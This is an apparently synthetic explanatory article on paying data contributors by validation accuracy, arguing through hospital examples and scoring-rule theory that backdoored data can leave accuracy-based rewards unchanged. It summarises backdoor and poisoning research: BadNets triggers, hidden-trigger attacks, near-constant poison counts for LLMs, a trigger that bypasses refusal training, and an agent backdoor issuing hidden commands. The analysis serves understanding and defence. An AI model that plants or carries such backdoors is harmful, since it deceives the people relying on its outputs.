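# Backdoored data and rewards based on validation accuracy

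## How data sources are paid by validation accuracy, and what a backdoor is

In collaborative machine learning, several parties train one model on their combined data, usually because none of them has enough data alone. The standard example is a group of hospitals; another is a group of banks that want a better fraud detector. Gathering and labelling data costs money, so researchers have proposed paying each party according to how much its data improves the model. They commonly measure improvement by the model's accuracy on labelled examples that were not used in training. A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from doctored training data and that acts only on inputs carrying a particular mark. On all other inputs the model can behave normally. In a one-sentence remark in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026)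 suggested that a party could add a backdoor to its data and change the trained model without changing its accuracy. Paying by accuracy may then fail to make honest data earn strictly more than any other submission. They ran no experiment with backdoors, so the remark is a conjecture.

### Three hospitals and a mediator

For example, three hospitals, A, B and C, might want a model that sorts microscope images of cells into ten types. Each hospital is a data source, a party that submits a dataset for joint training and receives a reward for it. A mediator trusted by all three trains the model, puts a value on the data and sets the rewards. The mediator also keeps a validation set of correctly labelled images that it uses only to score the trained model.

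The hospitals never see the validation set. Drawing on earlier work, Sim and colleagues explain that a source that knew the exact validation examples could raise its score by discarding data irrelevant to them. Secrecy prevents this, but it does not add images with a backdoor's mark to the validation set, and a mediator who doesn't know about the mark can't add them either.

Sim and colleagues also assume that each source submits one dataset under one identity, which the mediator can check against something like a business registration number. Without that assumption, a hospital could register twice and be paid twice, which is a different problem from the one here.

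### Accuracy as the value of data

A data valuation function assigns a number to the dataset of one source or to the combined data of a group. A coalition is any group of sources whose data the mediator trains on together, including the empty group and the full set of three.

Suppose the mediator trains a model on the data of coalition $S$. For an input $x$, the model gives a probability $p_S(k \mid x)$ to each class $k$. The class with the highest probability is the most likely class, or top label. Validation accuracy is the share of the $m$ validation examples $(x_j, y_j)$ on which the most likely class is the correct one:

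$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_k \, p_S(k \mid x_j) = y_j\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the top label is right and 0 when it is wrong. The probabilities affect it only by determining which class ranks first.

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) and *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) brought this measure into data valuation. Both allowed any score of model performance and used accuracy on held-out examples as a leading case. Ghorbani and Zou gave the example of a thousand patients whose records train a small neural network to predict heart disease, and asked how to compensate each patient given the network's accuracy on other people. They defined a record's value relative to the learning algorithm, the performance score and everybody else's records. Jia and colleagues were building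 a data market with one of the largest hospitals in the United States, where patients would submit parts of their medical records and analysts would pay to train models on them. They needed a way to split the analysts' money. *What is my data worth?* (Jia, 2020), a plain-language account of this work, treated the question as one of dividing a profit among the people who jointly produced it.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025) list test accuracy among the common measures of usefulness, and pricing among the common uses of the Shapley value, along with selecting data, weighting models and explaining predictions.

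Paying by validation accuracy does penalise some bad data. Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 health centres that had recruited patients for the UK Biobank, a large medical database, by how much each centre's data improved or worsened models that predict cancer. For colon cancer, one centre, Nottingham, had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the whole population, but the ages of diagnosed and healthy patients at Nottingham did not differ significantly, and they suspected that this mismatch harmed the model. In a separate test, mislabelled training examples were among those with the lowest values. A saboteur who simply scrambled labels would therefore tend to lose money, but a backdoor need not noticeably reduce accuracy.

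### Splitting the accuracy among the sources

In this example, the mediator trains a model on every coalition of the three hospitals and measures each model's validation accuracy. The numbers below are made up. With no data, the model guesses among ten classes and is right a tenth of the time.

| Coalition | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 |
| C | 0.60 |
| A and B | 0.80 |
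| A and C | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.72 |
| A, B and C | 0.86 |

What is B's data worth? On its own it lifts accuracy from 0.10 to 0.60, a gain of 0.50. Added to A's data it brings 0.10, and added to the data of both other hospitals it brings just 0.06. None of these is obviously the right number. A semivalue is a weighted average of them all:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_{|S|}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

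Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ sources, the sum runs over every coalition without source $i$, and $w_c$ is the weight on each coalition of $c$ sources. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1 over all the coalitions in the sum, so $\sum_{c=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{c}w_c = 1$.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games and dates from 1953, is the semivalue that gives every coalition size the same total weight:

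$$w_c = \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{c}}$$

With three hospitals, a third of the weight goes to what a source adds to no data at all, a third to what it adds to one other source (a sixth for each of the two), and a third to what it adds to both others together. So

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.60) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.14) \approx 0.313$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.50) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.12) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.06) \approx 0.223$$

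C has the same numbers as B, so it also gets 0.223. We can also get these figures by adding the hospitals one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and averaging the accuracy each one adds. A adds 0.60 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.20 in the two where it comes second and 0.14 in the two where it comes last, which again averages 0.313.

Before rounding, the three values sum to exactly 0.76, the rise from 0.10 to 0.86. The sources therefore share the whole gain, a property Jia and colleagues call group rationality. They set the value of the empty coalition to zero, which amounts to subtracting 0.10 from every entry in the table. If the mediator pays £10,000 per percentage point of accuracy, A receives about £313,000, and B and C about £223,000 each.

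Different weights lead to different payments. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, describe two well-known alternatives. The leave-one-out value counts only what a source adds to all the others, so A would get 0.14 and B and C 0.06 each, and most of the gain in accuracy would be credited to nobody. The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally, which gives A 0.285 and B and C 0.195 each. Diehl and Wilson argue that much of the valuation is arbitrary even after the weights are chosen. For instance, somebody must decide what score a model gets when it has hardly any training data, and one widely used software package ignores coalitions of fewer than five data points by default. This matters to the hospitals because three quarters of B's Shapley value comes from comparing B's data alone with no data. Diehl and Wilson worry mainly about a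 dishonest valuer who picks the convention that favours a friend, whereas with backdoors an honest valuer faces a dishonest source.

Why not pay each hospital for the accuracy of its data alone, and avoid all this? The answer in the literature is fairness. Sim and colleagues require four things of a fair reward:

- A source that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Two sources that add the same to every coalition get the same.
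- A source that adds at least as much to every coalition as it would under some other set of submissions gets at least as much pay.
- If it also adds strictly more to some coalition, it gets strictly more pay.

Every semivalue meets the first three conditions. A semivalue meets the fourth when all its weights are positive, as the Shapley value's are.

Under these conditions, each hospital's reward depends on what the others contribute. Suppose C's images were copies of B's, and training on both was no better than training on B's alone. The accuracy for B and C together would then be 0.60, and for all three 0.80. B's Shapley value would fall from 0.223 to 0.183, although B had changed nothing. That seems right, since B's data would no longer be unique. Sim and colleagues computed an example with a score based on predicted probabilities instead of accuracy. One source held 400 data points,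 another held 300 new ones, and a third held 250, all copied from the first. Valued alone, the copied data scored slightly higher than the new data, 0.135 to 0.131. The Shapley value reversed the order, with 0.042 for the copied data and 0.049 for the new data.

A source's semivalue depends on the other sources, so computing it exactly requires a score for every coalition. Three sources require eight models, and twenty require about a million. A handful of hospitals can do the full calculation, but researchers use approximations when there are many contributors. Jia and colleagues proved that one of their approximations needs a number of model evaluations that grows only a little faster than the number of contributors.

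Whatever the weights, every term in the sum is a difference between two validation accuracies, so a source's data can affect its own reward only through those accuracies.

### Pooled data, federated training and actual payment

In the setup so far, the hospitals send their images to the mediator, typically over a secure platform. The mediator can look at any image, compare it with its label, run statistical tests on the whole collection and retrain the model on any coalition's data. A dishonest source controls only the contents of its own dataset.

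Federated training leaves each hospital's data at the hospital. In its most popular form, the mediator sends the current model to the hospitals, each hospital trains it for a few steps on its own images, and each sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. The mediator averages these updates, sends out the new model and starts another round. This helps with privacy, because an update cannot contain more information than the data used to compute it. But the mediator can no longer look at an image and check its label, and a dishonest hospital now controls its local training as well as its data. Sim and colleagues limited their proofs to settings without these repeated exchanges and left truthfulness in federated training to future work.

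Most of the working systems are federated, and they do not pay by accuracy. *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* (Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz, 2025) lists several. MELLODDY trained models across the private compound libraries of ten competing drug companies, FeatureCloud runs federated infrastructure for clinical sites in Europe, and four groups of UK hospitals used federated training to develop a COVID-19 screening test. All of them rely on consortium agreements and cost-sharing among partners who had vetted each other, rather than on a market. Researchers have designed marketplaces where data holders would sell model updates to a buyer, but Song and colleagues, who built a benchmark to test these designs, report that nobody has yet deployed such a marketplace at scale.

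A partial exception is Gauntlet, a payment system described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025). It ran live on the Bittensor blockchain for 20,000 rounds during the training of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone with an internet connection could send in updates. Validators measured how much an update reduced the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error), ranked the contributors on the results and paid them in tokens with real value. *Covenant-72B* (2026) then used the same mechanism to train a model of 72 billion parameters, again with open participation. So paying strangers for model updates works in practice, and at a respectable size. But the contributors mostly sold computing power. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, they trained on a public collection of web text and were scored on loss rather than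 accuracy. The hospital scheme, with private data and payment by validation accuracy, remains a research proposal.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or a rare word in a text, and a target class that the model should output whenever the trigger appears. The attacker then creates poisoned examples, which are training examples that link the trigger to the target class, and submits them among honest ones. Ordinary training on this mix teaches the model both the real task and the link. The trained model then classifies ordinary inputs correctly but assigns inputs with the trigger to the target class.

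In the hospital example, C might submit good images of all ten cell types plus some poisoned ones. The finished model would normally recognise diseased cells well, but it would report healthy cells whenever an image had a small coloured square in the corner.

Researchers judge such an attack by the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger (clean accuracy) and the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class (the attack success rate). The attacker wants both to be high. When the validation set contains only ordinary images, validation accuracy measures clean accuracy and gives no information about the attack success rate.

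Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the best-known early demonstration in *BadNets*. Their first experiments used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They trained a backdoored network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoored networks' error rates on clean digits were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and sometimes slightly lower. On triggered digits, the networks gave the attacker's answer more than 99.9% of the time.

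The larger test used photographs of American traffic signs. A network had to find the signs and sort them into stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, meant to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | not applicable |
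| Yellow square as trigger | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb as trigger | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower as trigger | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The often-cited loss of under 1% on clean images from this work holds for the yellow square, but accuracy rose slightly with the flower and fell 2.9 points with the bomb. With the yellow square, clean accuracy on speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and a rise on warning signs offset much of that drop in the average. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

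The attack in *BadNets* differs from the hospital scheme in two ways. The attacker was a company to which a user had outsourced the training, so it could change the training procedure as well as the data, which a hospital that contributes to a pool can't do. The poisoned examples were also crude, such as a stop sign with a visible sticker and the label "speed limit", and a mediator who looked through the pooled images might well notice them.

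*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019), which Sim and colleagues cite in their remark, describes an attack that removes both of these differences. The attacker supplies data, and the victim trains a model on it. Each poisoned image looks like an ordinary member of the target class and is correctly labeled, so a person checking images against labels would find nothing wrong. But the images contain faint changes that make a neural network's internal representation of them resemble that of an image from another class with the trigger added. Training on them teaches the model to treat the trigger as a sign of the target class, even though the trigger never appears in the training images.

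Saha and colleagues tested this mainly on pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The victim took a ready-made network and retrained its last layer to tell the two classes apart. An honest model reached a clean accuracy of 99.3%. The attacker added between 50 and 400 poisoned images to the 800 good ones of the target class, with these average results over ten pairs:

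| Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.8% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 98.2% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 97.6% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 96.1% | 78.6% |

(The success rates follow from the accuracy on triggered images, because with only two classes every misread image lands in the attacker's class.)

The attack was less effective with twenty classes than with two. It succeeded on 69.3% of triggered images when the attacker tried to turn a single class into the target, but on only 30.7% when the attacker tried to turn any class into the target. It also weakened when the victim retrained more layers of the network. The attacker had designed the poisoned images around the same pretrained network that the victim used, so a dishonest hospital would presumably find it harder to attack a mediator who trained a model from scratch.

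The table also shows that more poisoned data made the backdoor more reliable but lowered clean accuracy further, which matters when payment depends on accuracy. Clean accuracy was half a percentage point lower even with the mildest attack, but results varied by about a point between pairs of classes, so a drop that small is hard to tell from chance.

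## What it means for a backdoor to leave predictions unchanged

The remark by Sim and colleagues concerns a source that alters its data, and so the trained model, "as long as it does not change the most likely class". If this condition applied to every input, it would exclude nearly every backdoor. For example, an attack that uses a sticker on a stop sign succeeds only if the sticker changes the model's prediction from "stop" to "speed limit". The condition therefore makes sense only if we specify the inputs on which the most likely class stays the same. Only the validation examples matter for the mediator's rewards.

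Three cases fit the phrase more or less well:

| What the backdoor changes | Top labels on clean inputs | Top labels on triggered inputs | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | Same | Same | Exactly the same |
| Labels on triggered inputs | Same | Many differ | Exactly the same |
| Labels on some clean inputs too | A few differ | Many differ | Usually a little lower |

### An example of each case

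In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor that changes only a model's probabilities. They fine-tuned four language models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions with six options each. When a question contained the trigger, the model spread its probability almost evenly over the options while still ranking its original answer first. They counted the attack as successful whenever the trigger made the model less certain. With the simplest trigger, this happened on every test question for three of the models and on 97.2% for the fourth. The harm is that people stop trusting correct answers. In the hospital example, a model that gave the right cell type a probability of only 0.2 might lead to unnecessary tests for patients.

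It is unclear whether a data source could plant such a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues trained the models themselves, using a loss that pulled the probabilities on triggered questions towards an even spread, but a hospital that only submits images and labels doesn't choose the loss.

Backdoors that change labels only on triggered inputs are closer to what people usually mean by the word, and for simple models there is a proof that they can be perfect. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, considered a trigger that uses a part of the input that clean data never use, such as a corner pixel that is black in every honest image. Suppose a linear classifier gives input $x$ the score $f \cdot x$ and assigns it to one of two classes, $y = 1$ or $y = -1$, by the sign of the score. Let $u$ be the unused direction,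 so that $u \cdot x = 0$ for every clean input. The attacker adds one example, $ru$, with the label 1. We can split the classifier into $f = g + hu$, where $g$ has no component along $u$. The training loss then also splits in two:

$$\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|g\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\text{clean}} \max(0,\, 1 - y\, g \cdot x)\right] + \left[\tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \lambda \max(0,\, 1 - hr)\right]$$

The terms with squares keep the weights small, and $\lambda$ sets how much the data count relative to them. The first bracket is the loss on the dataset without the poison, so training finds the same $g$ as before. The second bracket contains only the poison and is smallest at some positive $h$. On a clean input, the $hu$ part contributes nothing, so the score is the same as that of a model trained without the poison. Adding enough of $u$ to any input makes its score positive.

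Peinemann and colleagues proved that, in linear models, a single example can install a backdoor that no test on clean inputs could reveal, however precise the score. For neural networks, they proved that one example can install a backdoor under certain conditions, but they only bounded its effect on clean inputs and did not rule it out. They did not address whether a mediator who looked through the data would notice the odd example.

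Most experiments with neural networks fall into the remaining case, in which the backdoor also changes the model's predictions on some clean inputs. This happened with Gu and colleagues' yellow square and Saha and colleagues' hidden triggers. More recently, in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) trained a model to detect voltage faults in a simulated power grid. Its accuracy on clean data was 0.87 without the backdoor and 0.84 with it. Their attacker also took part in training, through a second network that generated the triggers, so the drop in accuracy might differ for an attacker who only supplied data.

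### Why accuracy misses the change

Accuracy can miss a backdoor for two separate reasons, and a remedy for one does nothing about the other.

Accuracy is a coarse score because it depends only on which class comes first. Suppose a validation image shows a diseased cell. The honest model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, and the model trained on C's poisoned data gives it 0.60. The other nine classes share the remaining 0.40, so none of them can overtake it. The image counts as correct in both cases and adds exactly $1/m$ to the accuracy. The correct class could even fall to just above 0.10 and still come first, if the other nine shared the rest evenly. A score that used the probability itself, such as the log score, would reflect the drop.

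Accuracy is also coarse because it is a single number, the share of validation images classified correctly. It stays the same if ten images go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, or if an image goes from one wrong class to another. Keeping the most likely class the same on every validation image is therefore sufficient to keep accuracy the same, but not necessary.

The other reason is coverage: the validation set contains no triggered images. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, provide a good illustration. They trained the same type of network on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using four different triggers:

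| Trigger | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Black square, fixed place | 74% | 93% |
| Black square, random place | 53% | 92% |
| Faint wave pattern | 63% | 93% |
| Faint low-variance pattern | 6% | 93% |

One of these backdoors barely worked and another worked three times out of four, yet the accuracies are within a point of each other. All four models had poisoned training data, so the table compares triggers and includes no model trained on clean data. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) likewise warned in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* that validation accuracy can't reliably reveal a backdoor.

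*Confidence Matters* (2022) reports that a backdoored model's probabilities for its answers on clean data stay fairly stable as the attacker adds poison. If that holds generally, a drop from 0.90 to 0.60 on a clean image would be unusual, and most of the problem in practice would lie in the images that the validation set lacks.

### The condition for an unchanged reward

An unchanged accuracy in the final model isn't enough to leave the payments unchanged, because the mediator also scores models trained on smaller coalitions. Write $v(S)$ for the accuracy of coalition $S$ when source $i$ submits its true data, and $v'(S)$ for the accuracy when it submits poisoned data instead. Everybody else submits the same data in both cases, and the training is otherwise identical. Coalitions without source $i$ then have the same accuracy as before, and those terms cancel when we subtract one semivalue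 from the other:

$$\phi'_i - \phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_{|S|}\left[v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{i\})\right]$$

The source's reward therefore stays the same if the backdoor doesn't change accuracy in any coalition that contains the source and has positive weight in this sum. The reward could also stay the same if a loss in one coalition cancelled a gain in another, but an attacker who can't see the validation set or the other sources' data has no way to arrange that.

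The Shapley value gives every coalition a positive weight, so the condition covers all coalitions that contain the source. If it holds, every coalition has the same accuracy as before, and every other source's reward is unchanged too.

In the three-hospital example, C belongs to four coalitions. Suppose its poison has no effect on accuracy in the full pool but does some damage in the smaller ones. The poisoned figures are again made up:

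| Coalition | C honest | C poisoned | Weight in C's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1/3 |
| A and C | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1/6 |
| A, B and C | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1/3 |

A buyer who tested only the final model would see no difference. But C's reward changes by

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-0.06) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-0.01) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-0.02) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0) = -0.025$$

At £10,000 per percentage point, C loses £25,000. The total payout depends only on the full pool, so it stays the same, and the money C loses goes to the other two hospitals. A gains £15,000 and B gains £10,000 because their data now add more to C's weakened data. Most of C's loss comes from the model trained on C's data alone.

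Other weights can split the effects oddly. C's leave-one-out value is the full pool's accuracy minus that of the pool of A and B. C's poison changes neither figure, so C loses nothing. B's leave-one-out value is the full pool's accuracy minus that of the pool of A and C. The poison lowers the accuracy of the A and C pool from 0.80 to 0.79, so B's reward rises from 0.06 to 0.07.

The backdoor is likely to do more damage in small coalitions that include C, because poisoned images make up a larger share of their data. If the three hospitals submit equal numbers of images and 6% of C's are poisoned, the poisoned share is 6% for C alone, 3% with one partner and 2% in the full pool. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) warn in *SoK* that a large share of poisoned data can substantially harm the model's performance on its original task, while a small share hardly affects it.

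*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how poisoning affects clean accuracy in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model has two classes of data, each a bell-shaped cloud of points, and a fraction $\pi$ of one class carries a trigger and the wrong label. The poison makes one class easier to classify correctly and the other harder. For small $\pi$, these effects nearly cancel, leaving a change in clean accuracy proportional to $\pi^2$. Under this rule, a loss of 0.9 percentage points for C alone would shrink to 0.1 points in a pool of three equal hospitals, or one image in a thousand. Real networks need not follow the rule, and the analysis assumes unlimited training data, but it gives an idea of how much pooling can reduce the visible loss of accuracy.

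### When a small loss disappears in the noise

If a backdoor does cost some accuracy, would anybody notice? Suppose that the mediator has 1,000 validation images and that C's poison lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, or five images. A different random selection of 1,000 images would also have given a slightly different accuracy. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for an accuracy of 0.86 is

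$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{1000}} \approx 0.011$$

That is 1.1 percentage points, about twice the loss we are looking for.

This overstates the difficulty somewhat, because we would test both models on the same images. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes the variation due to some questions being harder than others. The comparison then depends only on the images where the models disagree. Say that 20 images went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{35}/1000$, or 0.6 percentage points, so the half-point loss is 0.85 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. Chance alone produces a gap of more than one standard error 32% of the time, a level of evidence that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls very weak.

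The three-point loss that Jean and Kuniyilh found would be easier to detect. On 1,000 images, it would be 1.9 standard errors if we treated the two accuracies as independent, just short of the threshold. If we compared predictions image by image, with 50 newly wrong and 20 newly right, it would be 3.6 standard errors.

But the mediator can't make either comparison, because both require a model trained on the data C should have submitted, which only C has. The mediator can only compare models trained with and without C's actual submission. Accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.855 when C joins A and B, and the mediator has no reason to expect 0.86, so C looks like an honest hospital with slightly less useful images. I think this is a bigger obstacle to detection than sampling error, since a larger validation set doesn't remove it.

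C's pay also varies by chance, because training a neural network involves randomness, for instance in the order of the examples. Suppose that retraining typically moves each model's accuracy by half a point, independently of the others. C's Shapley value combines the accuracies of seven trained models, and it typically varies by a third of a point, or about £3,300. If C's poison lowers accuracy by half a point in all four of its coalitions, its Shapley value falls by the same amount, because the weights add up to 1. C then loses £5,000, which is one and a half times the ordinary variation in its pay.

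The estimated value of a single data point can be mostly noise. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) describes an experiment that estimated the Shapley values of CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seed used in training. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.04, where 1 means the same order each time and 0 means no relation. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) treats this instability as a serious limit on any method that retrains the model for each coalition. A hospital's whole dataset affects accuracy much more than one image, so its value should be far more stable.

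The content of the validation set also matters, even when training has no randomness. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026), adding noise to the validation examples substantially lowered the positive Shapley values of training examples. An unexpectedly low payment to C could therefore have several innocent explanations.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

The less poison an attacker needs, the easier it is to keep the damage to clean accuracy small. Researchers used to describe the requirement as a percentage of the training data, which would make large datasets hard to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100,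 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models, but not with 100. The same pattern appeared when an existing model was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the attack, and the model still behaved normally without the trigger.

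The main experiment used a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Anthropic called this behaviour low-stakes and said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

*SilentCall* (2026) gives some evidence on a more complex behaviour, a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a hidden command to outside software. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it did so commonly only from about 1,000. Again, what mattered was the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the stage of training, so the higher figure may not be due to complexity alone.

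Image classifiers can also learn a backdoor from a small amount of poisoned data. Truong and colleagues found the wave pattern extremely effective when they replaced only 2% of one class in CIFAR-10, or about 60 of roughly 30,000 images given how they split the data. A weaker trigger needs more poison. In Seddik and Seddik's simplified model, cutting the share of poison by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong for a linear classifier, but only about three times as strong for a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do.

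These results favour an attacker in a large pool. C adds the same number of poisoned images to every coalition it joins, so the backdoor can survive as other hospitals add data, while the poisoned share falls and clean accuracy suffers less. When C is alone, no other hospital's data dilutes its poisoned images. The *SilentCall* experiments found that clean examples keep a backdoor conditional on its trigger, and that the backdoor stops being hidden once poisoned examples outnumber clean ones. A hospital with a small dataset might need so many poisoned images that the model trained on its data alone misreads ordinary cells, and under the Shapley value that model carries a third of the weight in the hospital's reward.

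## Whether the source is paid the same or paid more

A hospital decides what to submit before it knows which images the mediator will use for scoring, so it can only compare the payments it expects for honest data and for the same data plus a backdoor. If the expected payments are equal, the payment scheme gives it no reason to choose one over the other. If the expected payment is higher with the backdoor, the scheme gives it a reason to add one.

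### What counts as honest data

Sim and colleagues call a source's honest submission its true dataset, the one that fully captures what the source knows beyond what the mediator knows. It can differ from the raw data. A hospital may correct outliers, or add mirrored copies of its images with the same labels, because a mirrored cell is still the same type of cell. Even synthetic images from a generative model can be honest. Sim and colleagues suggest that the mediator do such useful augmentation itself, so that no source has a reason to.

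Altered pixels alone therefore don't make a dataset dishonest. The poisoned images of Saha and colleagues had faint changes and correct labels, as ordinary augmented images generally do. The two differ in what a model learns from them. A model trained on C's true dataset predicts what C's evidence supports, but one with C's backdoor predicts healthy cells whenever the trigger is present, even though C doesn't believe the trigger indicates healthy cells.

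Write $\bar{D}_i$ for the true dataset of source $i$, $D_i$ for any other dataset it might submit, and $\mathcal{O}$ for the relevant things it doesn't know, such as the validation set and the other sources' data. A reward rule $r$ is truthful for source $i$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{O} \mid \bar{D}_i}\left[r(D_i; \mathcal{O})\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{O} \mid \bar{D}_i}\left[r(\bar{D}_i; \mathcal{O})\right] \quad \text{for every } D_i$$

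The expectation averages over all possible values of $\mathcal{O}$, weighted by their probability given the true dataset. The rule is strictly truthful if the inequality is strict whenever $D_i$ leads to different model parameters. Submissions that don't change the parameters, such as the same images in another order, may earn the same reward.

Plain truthfulness is a weak property. A mediator who paid every hospital £100,000 regardless of what it sent would satisfy it, since no submission could earn more than the honest one. Sim and colleagues therefore prefer the strict version.

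### The remark about accuracy

The remark about backdoors comes right after their proof that a different reward rule, based on predicted probabilities, is strictly truthful. They ask whether accuracy would also be strictly truthful when the sources can't see the validation set. They answer that it "may not be", because a source can "perturb its data to result in different model parameters", for example with backdoor triggers, without changing the most likely class.

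The argument has four premises:

- Validation accuracy depends on the trained model only through its top labels on the validation images. This is true by definition.
- A source can alter its data so that the parameters change and those top labels stay the same. For linear models, the proof by Peinemann and colleagues provides such a case. Experiments with neural networks have mostly found small changes in accuracy instead of none.
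- The source can do this without seeing the validation set. The labels must therefore stay the same on every input that might appear there, and in every coalition that affects the source's pay.
- Strict truthfulness requires every submission that changes the parameters to earn less on average, so a single exception rules it out.

These premises don't require a backdoor, because any change in the probabilities that keeps their ranking the same would satisfy them. For some models it is easy to find an exception and replace "may not be" with "is not". Suppose a model predicts only whether a stained cell is diseased, and starts out treating every disease rate as equally likely. Hospital A's data contain three diseased stained cells and one healthy one, so the model trained on them gives a probability of disease of $(3+1)/(4+2) = 2/3$. If A submits every image twice, the probability becomes $7/10$.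 The parameters have changed, but both models classify every stained cell as diseased, so they have the same accuracy on any validation set.

Duplication can still cost A money when others join. Suppose B has seen three healthy stained cells and no diseased ones. The honest pool then has three diseased cells and four healthy ones, and the model predicts "healthy" with a probability of $5/9$. With A's duplicates, the pool has six diseased cells and five healthy ones, and the model predicts "diseased", which has a probability of only $4/9$ on the honest data.

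A backdoor can avoid even this loss. Suppose the model estimates a separate disease rate for images with a coloured square in the corner, and no validation image has one. C adds images with the square, labelled "healthy". These change the parameters for marked images but not the predictions for unmarked ones, whichever hospitals are in the coalition, so C gets the same reward as it would have with honest data.

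### Proper and strictly proper scores

The distinction between truthful and strictly truthful comes from the theory of scoring rules, which statisticians developed to assess forecasts such as a 70% chance of rain. A scoring rule gives a number $S(q, y)$ to the prediction $q$ when the outcome is $y$. Suppose higher scores are better and the forecaster believes the probabilities are $p$. The rule is proper if

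$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[S(q, y)\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[S(p, y)\right] \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $q = p$. An honest forecast is therefore always among the best choices under a proper rule, and it is the only best choice under a strictly proper one.

Suppose a pathologist thinks that a cell has a 70% chance of being diseased. The table gives the expected scores for four probabilities the pathologist could report. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

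| Reported probability of disease | Expected accuracy | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.93 | 0.27 |
| 0.70 (honest) | 0.70 | −0.61 | 0.21 |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.66 | 0.23 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.30 |

The log and Brier scores are strictly proper, so the honest report scores best under both. Accuracy is the same for any report above one half, so the overconfident 0.95 gets the same accuracy as the honest report. Under the log score, 0.95 does worse than even 0.40, which gets the label wrong.

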